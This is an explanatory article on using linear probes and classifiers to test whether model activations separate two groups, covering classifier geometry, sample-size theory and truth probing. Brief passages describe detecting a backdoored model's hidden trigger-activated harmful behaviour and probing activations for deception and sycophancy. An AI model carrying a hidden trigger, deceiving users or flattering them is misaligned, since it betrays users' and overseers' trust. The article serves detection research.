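# Linear probes and support vector classifiers as tests of whether a model separates two groups of representations

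## What does it mean for a model to separate two groups linearly?

Linear probing is a method for studying what information a neural network holds internally. A researcher picks two kinds of input, records the numbers that the network computes for each, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart from those numbers alone. This classifier, called a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a threshold. Training the probe leaves the network's own weights unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 work on word embeddings, and Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the same idea for vision networks in 2016. One much-studied case is the difference between true and false statements.

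### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In large models an activation has thousands of entries, so at a given layer and token position, each statement is represented by a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a collection of statements forms a cloud of points.

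Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, links the layers: each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer l in two steps:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position separately. The stream at any layer equals the input embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

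Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compiled sets of short, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false, and ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they took the residual stream at layer 15, at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. They chose this position after a preliminary experiment in which they copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and looked for the positions where this shifted the model's true-or-false answer. The position mattered because, when they used the last word instead, the largest variation sometimes followed the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

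### Hyperplanes and convex hulls

A hyperplane is the set of points x that satisfy w·x + b = 0, where w is a vector of weights, w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and b is a single number. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and for a given w, b sets how far the hyperplane is from the origin. The value of w·x + b is positive for points on one side of the hyperplane and negative for points on the other.

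Two groups of activations are linearly separable if there is a vector w and a number b such that w·x + b is positive for every member of one group and negative for every member of the other. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, leave out b and require a direction along which every member of one group scores lower than every member of the other. The two definitions are equivalent for finitely many points, because b can be chosen to put the threshold between the two groups' scores.

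Suppose three true statements are at (2, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 0) and three false ones are at (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 1). Each group forms a triangle, and the vertical line x₁ = 1, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1, separates the two triangles.

The triangles are the convex hulls of the two groups. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Two finite groups are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. If w·x + b is positive at every point of one group and negative at every point of the other, it is also positive at every weighted average of the first group and negative at every weighted average of the second, so no point can belong to both hulls. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, let p and q be the closest pair of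 points with one in each hull, and consider the hyperplane halfway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. No point of p's group can lie closer to this hyperplane than p, or beyond it, because a small step from p towards such a point would stay inside the hull and come nearer to q. The same holds for q's group, so the hyperplane separates the two.

The simplest failure of linear separation is the XOR ("exclusive or") case. For example, a model's activations might have only two coordinates, where the first is 1 if the city is in the country named and the second is 1 if the statement contains "not". The true statements "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in France" then sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the false statements "Beijing is in France" and "Beijing is not in China" sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each group's hull is a diagonal of the square formed by these points,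 and the diagonals cross at (½, ½), so no line separates true from false. The two coordinates determine the truth value, but a linear classifier cannot recover it from them. If a further layer adds the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate, a linear classifier can separate the groups, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ equals ½ for both true statements and −½ for both false ones.

Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one that separates true from false negations of those statements. A direction that sorts one set correctly therefore sorts the other backwards. The two directions are at right angles further up and line up in later layers.

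### The basic procedure

A separability test begins with two labelled groups of inputs. The researcher runs each input through the model, records the activation at one layer and one token position, and splits the activations at random into a training part and a held-out part. A linear classifier fitted to the training part then labels the held-out examples, and the share it gets right is the held-out accuracy. Marks and Tegmark used an 80/20 split, so one of their sets, with 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y", has 1,584 for fitting and 396 for the test. If the researcher also uses scores to choose a setting, such as the layer, those scores must come from examples outside the final test, because the best score among forty layers will be high partly by luck.

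Belinkov points out that a score from this procedure depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on the model and its training data. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of this kind is well defined only once it names the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. For example, the "larger than" statements and their "smaller than" counterparts separate along opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter version.

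### Perfect separation, accuracy and AUROC

Two groups of points are perfectly separated if some hyperplane classifies all of them correctly. This doesn't guarantee that the hyperplane will classify new examples correctly, and it can easily happen by chance when there are few points in many dimensions. Held-out accuracy measures performance on new examples, but it depends on the threshold and on the relative sizes of the groups. If 95% of the statements are true, a classifier that labels every statement true has 95% accuracy.

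AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The true statement has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Accuracy is four out of six with the threshold at 0.45, and five out of six with it at 0.3. An AUROC of 1 means that w separates the examples perfectly for some choice of b, though perhaps not the classifier's current b. A probe can therefore have an AUROC of 1 but an accuracy of 50% on a new dataset, if all the scores have shifted to one side of the old threshold.

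Barez and colleagues describe a case where AUROC is a suitable measure. Researchers had a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that appeared only when the input contained a trigger, and a single direction in the residual stream separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. Scores along that direction therefore rank the inputs well, but anyone who wanted to use them for an alarm would still have to choose the score at which it goes off.

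### Why linear classifiers?

A more flexible classifier could find curved boundaries. The usual reason for using only flat ones is that attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by weight matrices. The input to a single MLP neuron is w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are the neuron's own weights. This is the same formula as the probe's. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call information that can be read this way "linearly accessible", since one neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each such step, but Barez and colleagues leave this out of their equations because, they argue, neighbouring weights can absorb most of it.

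So a later neuron could compute a separating hyperplane, but it may not be able to do much with the result, because the gap between the groups may be tiny. Hänni and colleagues analyze this problem for logical combinations of properties. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the readings for two properties, and a neuron outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. The neuron correctly computes whether both properties are present when the readings are exactly 0 or 1, but it can fail if they are only separable at 0.5. An input with both properties might read 0.51 and 0.51, which gives 0.02, while an input with only one might read 1 and 0.49, which gives 0.49, so the neuron responds more strongly to the wrong input. Hänni and colleagues prove that for some pairs of separable features, no choice of weights in an MLP layer makes the combination separable. They therefore prefer a stricter condition, which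 requires the reading r·a(x) to be within a small error ε of the correct 0 or 1 for every input x. With ε = 0.1, the neuron gives at least 0.8 when both properties are present and at most 0.2 otherwise.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often cite separability results as evidence for the broader linear representation hypothesis. In the form Elhage and colleagues popularized, it holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. An activation is then approximately a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each Wᵢ is the direction for one feature and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are represented as directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week, whose representations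 lie on a circle.

Linear separability is a claim about one category in one set of activations. A category can be separable even when no single direction captures the variable it belongs to. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, for example, a line can separate Monday from the other six days. A feature can also be added linearly to an activation without being separable. Suppose a one-dimensional activation is the sum of two features, which contribute 1 and 2 when present. Its possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first feature is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no single threshold can separate the values where it is present from those where it is absent.

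A direction for detecting a feature also differs from a direction for changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that a probe's weights and a displacement between activations are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A to change coordinates, a displacement v becomes Av, while the probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings.

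Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and another feature adds (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) detect truth and ignore the other feature, because the weighted sum is 1 for the first vector and 0 for the second. But making a false statement's activation look like a true one's requires adding (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would raise truth by two units and lower the other feature by one.

### Four claims that a result may have to support

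If a probe correctly labels 98% of held-out statements about cities, the most modest conclusion is that the two groups' activations differ at that layer and position for statements of that kind. A held-out score well above chance is direct evidence for this.

Researchers often also want to claim that the model created the difference. This requires a comparison with the input, because a probe can succeed on a difference that was already there. If every false statement contained a word that no true one had, word counts would be enough to separate them. Careful data can rule out some such shortcuts. For example, if a dataset pairs Paris and Tokyo with France and Japan in all four ways, and each statement is represented by the sum of its word vectors, the average of the two true sums equals the average of the two false ones. The hulls therefore meet, and no linear classifier can separate the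 sums. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to study how a model might build the distinction between true and false. In their training data, true statements tended to occur alongside other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later tokens.

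A stronger reading is that the separation reflects the named category, here truth, rather than another property that varies with it. In the city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe that detects likely wording would also do well. In the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, which helps researchers distinguish truth from probability. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed".

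The strongest claim is that the model uses the difference, meaning that changing it would change later computation or output. A probe's score doesn't establish this, because the probe's training doesn't take into account what the model later predicts. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of the method. Lee and colleagues define the hypothesis with separate conditions for forming a linear representation and for using it, and the second requires an intervention on the activations. Marks and Tegmark found that shifting activations along the directions of different probes had very different effects on LLaMA-2-13B's answers, even though the probes classified Spanish–English translation statements about equally well.

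## Which linear classifiers are used, and what direction does each one find?

If one hyperplane separates two finite groups of points, infinitely many do, because a small enough tilt leaves every point on its own side. Methods of fitting a linear classifier use different rules to choose one of them, and can give very different directions on the same activations. Researchers who probe neural networks mostly use support vector classifiers, logistic regression, the difference of means and linear discriminant analysis. In the formulas below, x is an activation and its label y is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, so y(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the classifier labels x correctly.

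### Support vector classifiers

The hard-margin support vector classifier picks the separating hyperplane that lies farthest from the nearest points. It solves this problem:

minimise ||w||² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here ||w|| is the length of w. The constraint keeps every point out of the strip between the hyperplanes w·x + b = 1 and w·x + b = −1. These hyperplanes are 2/||w|| apart, so the shortest w gives the widest strip. The margin is the distance from the hyperplane in the middle of the strip to either edge, which is 1/||w||.

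Any strip that separates the two groups has to fit between p and q, the closest points of their convex hulls. The widest strip is therefore centered on the hyperplane halfway between p and q, and the solution w points along p − q.

Suppose group A consists of (2, 0) and (3, 4), and group B of (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Each hull is a line segment, and the closest points of the two hulls are (2, 0) and (0, 0), which are two units apart. The solution is w = (1, 0) and b = −1. The value of y(w·x + b) is 1 at (2, 0) and (0, 0), and 2 at the other two points. Points on the edges of the strip, here (2, 0) and (0, 0), are the support vectors. They alone determine w, so deleting the other two points would not change the solution. In general, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where each αᵢ is at least zero and is positive only for support vectors. In this example, both support vectors have α = ½.

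In real data, the support vectors are often the ambiguous cases. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict sex from the activations of a vision model that identifies individual gorillas. Blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to tell from adult females, were about four times as common among the support vectors as in the training data.

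If the hulls meet, no w satisfies all the constraints. The soft-margin version allows violations at a price:

minimise ½||w||² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

The quantity in the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point outside the strip on its own side, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the point is past that side's edge. The penalty C sets how heavily this loss counts, and the factor ½ is a convention.

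C can change the direction as well as the number of errors. In the four-point example, any C of at least ½ gives the hard-margin direction (1, 0). A smaller C widens the strip, so more points fall inside it and contribute to w. When all the points are inside and the groups are equal in size, every αᵢ equals C, so w points along the difference between the group means. In the example, this happens when C is below about 0.06, and w then points along (3, 1.5), about 27 degrees from (1, 0).

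### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns the same weighted sum into a probability. The probability that x belongs to the first group is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and fitting the classifier means minimising

Σ log(1 + e^−y(w·x + b))

A point on the boundary adds 0.69 to this loss, and a point with y(w·x + b) = 5 adds 0.007. Correctly classified points far from the boundary therefore have little effect, but unlike in a support vector classifier, their effect is never exactly zero.

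On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum, because once w and b separate the groups, doubling both always lowers it. Researchers commonly add a penalty proportional to ||w||², which keeps the weights finite. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that without a penalty, the length of w grows without limit under gradient descent, while its direction converges to the hard-margin support vector direction.

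This happens because the loss contains an exponential. As w grows, each point's weight in the next update falls roughly like e^−y(w·x), so the points nearest the boundary increasingly dominate. In the four-point example, (3, 4) is twice as far from the boundary as (2, 0). When y(w·x + b) is 10 for (2, 0), it is 20 for (3, 4), so (3, 4) has about 22,000 times less weight in the update. From then on, each update is almost entirely a combination of support vectors.

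For almost all datasets, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it can require increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, and can look negligible long before the direction has converged.

The theorem also has conditions that ordinary probes may not meet. It covers classifiers without a separate b. If a researcher adds b by appending a constant 1 to every activation, the limit minimises ||w||² + b² instead of ||w||², so it depends on where the origin is. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam lead to different solutions. They also cite Rosset and colleagues, who showed earlier that penalised logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. A fixed penalty generally gives a different direction. A very strong penalty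 keeps w close to zero, where all points have nearly equal weight, and if the groups are the same size, the direction is close to the difference of their means.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, encountered these issues with an image classifier. They fitted unpenalised logistic regression for 148 visual concepts with 100 training images each. All 148 training sets were perfectly separable, which happens easily with so few examples in so many dimensions. The length of w was therefore meaningless, so they used only its direction. The direction also depended on how the classifier was fitted, as Adam gave a noticeably different distribution of weights.

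### The difference of means and linear discriminant analysis

The difference-of-means direction is θ = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' average activations. A classifier that uses this direction, with its threshold halfway between the means, assigns each point to the group with the nearer mean. It has no penalty to choose and needs no optimisation. In the four-point example, the means are (2.5, 2) and (−0.5, 0.5), so θ = (3, 1.5). This direction separates the groups, but the gap between them along it is 1.79, compared with 2 along (1, 0).

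Linear discriminant analysis also takes into account how the points scatter around their means. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ now stands for the within-group covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates around their group means, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. If both groups are equally common and have normal distributions with the same Σ, no other classifier has higher accuracy than this one. If the noise is equally large in all directions and uncorrelated, the discriminant direction is the same as the difference of means.

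Σ is difficult to estimate because an activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. The estimate has no inverse if there are fewer examples than coordinates. A common remedy is to add a small number ε to each diagonal entry. As ε increases, the resulting direction gets closer to the difference of means.

### Why the weights can differ from the direction of difference

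Suppose two groups have means that differ by (1, 0), so the category affects only the first coordinate. The noise in each coordinate has variance 1, and the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.9. The discriminant weights are proportional to (1, −0.9), so the second coordinate gets almost as much weight as the first.

The second coordinate is useful because it contains much of the same noise as the first. The score x₁ − 0.9x₂ still differs by 1 between the two means, but its noise variance is only 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9² = 0.19. The threshold halfway between the means is 0.5 standard deviations from each mean on the first coordinate and 1.15 on the discriminant score. With normal noise and groups of equal size, accuracy is about 69% along the difference of means and 87% with the discriminant weights. The second coordinate gets a negative weight even though its mean is the same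 in both groups, so reading the weights as a description of the category would wrongly suggest that the category lowers that coordinate.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned about this mistake in brain research, where a large weight on an electrode can look like evidence that the signal comes from there. They noted that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. In one of their simulations, the groups differed only in channel 1, but the best classifier gave channel 2 twice as much weight. Channel 2 alone had a correlation of only 0.04 with the label, but including it raised the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

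Their correction converts the weights, which they call a filter, into an activation pattern:

a = Σₓw / Var(w·x)

Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data from both groups together. In the example above, the difference between the means adds 0.25 to the variance of the first coordinate, so its total variance is 1.25. Multiplying Σₓ by (1, −0.9) gives 1.25 − 0.81 = 0.44 for the first coordinate and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for the second. Dividing by the variance of the score, which is also 0.44, gives the pattern (1, 0), the true difference. The method works because each entry of Σₓw is the covariance between one coordinate and the classifier's score. A coordinate that only helps to cancel noise has no covariance with the score once the noise is fully cancelled.

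For linear discriminant analysis, the corrected direction is always the difference between the two groups' means, so a researcher with labelled groups could compute it directly. For logistic regression or a support vector classifier, the corrected direction can differ from the difference of means, because it describes whatever varies with that classifier's score.

Vision researchers call these directions concept activation vectors. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the term in 2018 for the vector perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary between images with and without a concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applied Haufe and colleagues' argument to these vectors and proposed a pattern-based version, which fits each activation coordinate as a linear function of the label. With two groups, this gives the difference of means. The pattern-based vector is more robust to noise than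 classifier weights, but *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that concepts that occur together in the training data can have similar vectors.

### Scaling and outliers

A change of units can change the classifier. If the first group has one example at (1, 1) and the second has one at (0, 0), the support vector direction and the difference of means both point along (1, 1), which weights the two coordinates equally. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 changes both directions to (1, 10). In the original units, the second coordinate then has 100 times the weight of the first, because the factor of 10 applies to both the weight and the coordinate. Penalised logistic regression is also affected, because a coordinate with larger values needs a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller penalty. Linear discriminant analysis without ε is unaffected, because Σ⁻¹ cancels the change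 of units.

Many researchers therefore standardise the activations first, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the variances equal but leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. The fitted weights then apply to the standardised coordinates, so researchers have to divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before comparing the weights with a difference of means in the original coordinates.

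The overall scale of the activations also matters. Multiplying them all by 10 has the same effect on a soft-margin classifier as multiplying C by 100. Activations usually grow over the layers of a transformer, so without standardisation the same C gives a weaker penalty in later layers. This may not affect the score much. When Nolting and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, AUROC on gorillas outside the training set changed by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network, although the training images that made up the probe did change.

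The classifiers also respond to different kinds of unusual points. If the point (3, 4) in the four-point example moves to (3, 40), the support vector classifier stays the same. The difference of means becomes (3, 19.5), and along that direction the group B point (−1, 1) scores higher than the group A point (2, 0), so no threshold separates the groups. Adding a group A point at (0, 2) to the original four points turns the support vector direction by 45 degrees, to (1, 1), and the difference of means by about 8 degrees.

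A mislabelled example deep inside the other group leaves the hard-margin problem without a solution. In the soft-margin version, the example's weight αᵢ can't exceed C, which limits its effect on the direction. Logistic regression similarly limits the weight of any single example. In linear discriminant analysis, an extreme point distorts both its group's mean and the covariance matrix.

### How far the classifiers agree on real activations

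Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, conflicting instructions from the developer's system prompt and from the user, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain prose. They fitted three classifiers to the model's residual stream at the last token before the answer, to predict which instruction the model would follow.

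The difference of means reached its highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.81 at layer 14, logistic regression reached 0.92 at layer 20, and a version of linear discriminant analysis reached 0.97 at layer 26. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine between their directions was 0.022 for the difference of means and discriminant analysis, 0.069 for the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 for logistic regression and discriminant analysis. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the difference of means was only slightly more aligned with the discriminant direction than a random direction would be.

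Balp-Straffon and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the three probes as equivalent for classification. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the prompt style already reached 0.80, so the difference of means added almost nothing.

Correlated noise can produce a large angle between a classifier's weights and the difference of means if the coordinates have different scales. Suppose the first coordinate is a signal plus noise and the second is one tenth of the same noise. The weights (1, −10) recover the signal perfectly, and they are 84 degrees away from the difference of means.

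Nolting and colleagues also found that the optimised classifiers outperformed the difference of means. In classifying the sex of gorillas outside the training set, the difference of means reached an AUROC of at most 0.77, while logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier peaked at about 0.91. The two optimised classifiers had nearly the same direction in the later layers. This fits Soudry and colleagues' result because the training data were perfectly separable, though the theorem does not strictly apply to classifiers trained with a penalty.

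In other data, the difference of means separates the groups about as well as a trained probe. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which examines reasoning and memorization in a 28-layer language model, reports near-perfect AUROC for both. The average cosine between the difference of means and the probe weights is 0.85, which still corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the difference of means with penalised logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three categories, which were deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim). They either took the representation at the last token of the relevant text or averaged over its tokens. They tested on held-out examples from the training datasets and on other datasets. The table lists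 the AUROC for the difference of means first, then for logistic regression.

| Category | Tokens | Same datasets | Different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Last | 0.948 / 0.996 | 0.696 / 0.571 |
| Deception | Average | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.679 / 0.722 |
| High stakes | Last | 0.885 / 0.968 | 0.687 / 0.686 |
| High stakes | Average | 0.962 / 0.993 | 0.737 / 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | Last | 0.976 / 0.975 | 0.879 / 0.847 |
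| Sycophancy | Average | 0.928 / 0.970 | 0.802 / 0.825 |

On the same datasets, logistic regression did better than the difference of means or about as well. On different datasets, it did better with averaged tokens, but the difference of means did at least as well with the last token. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers by how well the difference of means performed, which may have slightly favoured that method. These comparisons don't measure which of the two directions changes the model's behaviour more.

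The difference of means may also be easier to reproduce. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions fitted to separate halves of a set of topics. For English text at the last token, agreement between the halves was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression. With averaged tokens, the figures were 0.724 and 0.182. For Hausa with averaged tokens, the gap between the methods was too uncertain to tell them apart. The study also used layers where the difference of means was most consistent, which could favor that method. Still, a logistic probe's weights can change considerably when the training examples change, so researchers should refit the probe on different subsets before interpreting its weights.

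## How many examples does a separability test need?

A linear classifier can separate any two groups perfectly if there are few enough examples. It has a vector w of weights, one for each of the d coordinates of the activation x, and an offset b, which makes d + 1 adjustable numbers. With d + 1 examples or fewer, these numbers can almost always make w·x + b equal to 1 for every example in one group and −1 for every example in the other, however the researcher formed the groups. Perfect separation becomes informative only with many more examples, and a theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965 gives the number.

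### Cover's function-counting theorem

Each of N points can belong to either of two groups, so there are 2^N possible labellings. Cover's theorem gives the share of these that a hyperplane can separate. If the points are in general position in d dimensions, the share is

2^(1−N) × Σ C(N−1, k), with k running from 0 to d

C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1, not the penalty of a support vector classifier. *Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019) gives the formula for hyperplanes through the origin. Including an offset is equivalent to giving every point an extra coordinate equal to 1, which adds one term to the sum.

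Points in d dimensions are in general position if no line contains more than two of them, no plane more than three, and so on up to hyperplanes, which contain at most d. Points with continuous random noise in every direction meet this condition with probability 1. Datasets with duplicated inputs or a coordinate that is always zero violate it.

For four points in the plane, the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the XOR labelling and its reverse, in which each group occupies one diagonal. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the exceptions are the two labellings that put the inner point in one group and the outer three in the other. The arrangement determines which two labellings fail.

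The proof adds one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first N−1 points. A hyperplane that produces it also puts the new point on one side or the other, so the labelling extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. A hyperplane that has to pass through a given point has one degree of freedom fewer, so hyperplanes of this kind produce as many labellings as there would be for N−1 points in d−1 dimensions. If L(N, d) is the number of separable labellings, then

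L(N, d) = L(N−1, d) + L(N−1, d−1)

Three points in the plane have 8 separable labellings. Three points on a line have 6, because a single threshold cannot put the middle point in one group and the outer two in the other. These add up to the 14 found above.

### The count for 4,096 dimensions

The share in Cover's formula is also the probability of getting at most d heads in N−1 fair coin tosses. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, as in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this gives the following values:

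| Number of examples | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |

The share is one half when N is 2(d + 1). Mehlig shows that this is also the average number of randomly labelled points that can be added, one at a time, before separation fails. The share drops steeply around this point because the number of heads in thousands of tosses is rarely far from half. In the limit of many dimensions, the drop becomes a sudden jump at two points per dimension. Physicists call this threshold the Gardner capacity, and Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024) note in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* that mathematicians have since proved it for random data.

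If a probe perfectly separates 1,000 honest answers from 1,000 deceptive ones in 4,096 dimensions, that alone is not evidence that the model distinguishes the two groups, because the probe could have separated the same answers just as well if their labels had been assigned at random.

Cover's formula gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings of a large set divide it roughly in half, so very unequal groups can be separable by chance with many more examples than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, one group has a single member x. If all the points are random normal vectors in 4,096 dimensions, x·x is about 4,096, while the product of x with any other point is typically between −130 and 130. The direction of x therefore separates x from the rest, even if there are millions of other points.

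### Held-out accuracy, shuffled labels and confidence intervals

Held-out accuracy can distinguish a real difference from a chance one long before the number of examples reaches 2(d + 1). Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has independent normal noise with variance 1, and the means of the two groups are 4 units apart. The best possible classifier would have an accuracy of 98%. A difference-of-means classifier fitted to n examples from each group has an expected held-out accuracy of about

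Φ(8 / √(16 + 8,192/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 8,192/n comes from errors in the two estimated means, which add up over all the coordinates. Accuracy is 79% with 100 examples per group, 95% with 1,000 and 97% with 10,000. If the two groups had the same distribution, it would be 50% for any n. With 100 or 1,000 examples per group, some hyperplane separates the training data perfectly whether or not the groups really differ, so only the held-out score is informative. But a score of 79% from a small training set also understates how well a hyperplane could separate the groups.

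A shuffled-label test measures how well the whole procedure scores when the labels are unrelated to the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats every step, including any choice of layer or penalty, and records the final score. If k of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000. Repeating every step matters because selection can raise scores considerably. With 20 held-out examples and random labels, a single layer has about a 2% chance of reaching 75% accuracy. If the researcher picks the best of 40 layers on those same examples, and the layers' scores are independent, the chance is 57%.

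Researchers can also shuffle the labels and check whether the fitting data are still separable. This is an experimental version of Cover's count, and it doesn't require general position because it uses the actual activations. If most shuffled labellings are also separable, perfect separation under the real labels is no evidence that the two groups' representations differ.

Shuffling has to account for repetition in the data. If a dataset contains ten statements about each city and all ten share a label, the researcher should shuffle labels between cities, not between statements. Random labels can also be predictable on held-out data if the same word occurs in both the training and held-out data with the same label, because a probe can learn the label from the word's identity. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite several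 earlier studies in which linear probes scored highly on random control tasks, and they give this as one reason not to rely on probe accuracy alone. A shuffled-label test also can't identify which property a probe detects, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the input.

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty from having a limited number of test examples. If a probe correctly labels 18 of 20 held-out statements, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. Marks and Tegmark's held-out set of "larger than" statements has 396 examples, and if a probe labels 388 of them correctly, the interval runs from 96% to 99%. A perfect score on n examples is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n, or about 1% when n is 300.

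These intervals assume independent test examples, so they are too narrow if many statements share a template or a subject. Resampling whole groups, such as all the statements about one city, gives a more realistic interval. An interval for one fitted probe also leaves out the variation between training sets, which the researcher can only measure by drawing new training sets and refitting the probe.

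### When activations occupy fewer dimensions

Cover's count assumes general position, which fails if the activations lie in a space with fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the theorem to such data. For hyperplanes through the origin, their result uses the rank r, which is the number of dimensions the points span, and the Kruskal rank s, which is the largest number such that every set of s points is linearly independent (no point in the set is a weighted sum of the others). If s equals r, Cover's count holds with r in place of the number of coordinates. If s is smaller, the number of separable labellings lies between Cover's counts for s and r dimensions.

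Ten points in general position in the plane have 20 labellings that a line through the origin can separate. If five points lie on each axis instead, only four labellings are separable, because the signs of the two weights determine every label. Adding more points to the axes leaves the number at four.

Häberle and Bölcskei also generalise the threshold of two points per dimension. They divide the set that the data come from into components, count the dimensions each component spans, and find that the capacity is twice the lowest count. The component with the lowest count sets the limit because the capacity has to hold for almost every possible dataset, including one that lies entirely in that component.

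The relevant dimension for Cover's formula is the number of dimensions the data span, which can be much larger than their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the set. The curve (t, t², …, t^d) has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but any d + 1 distinct points on it are in general position, so points on this curve have as many separable labellings as points scattered throughout the space. For curved sets in general, Häberle and Bölcskei find that the number of separable labellings is higher when the set extends in more directions. Researchers therefore can't simply put an estimate of their activations' intrinsic dimension into Cover's formula.

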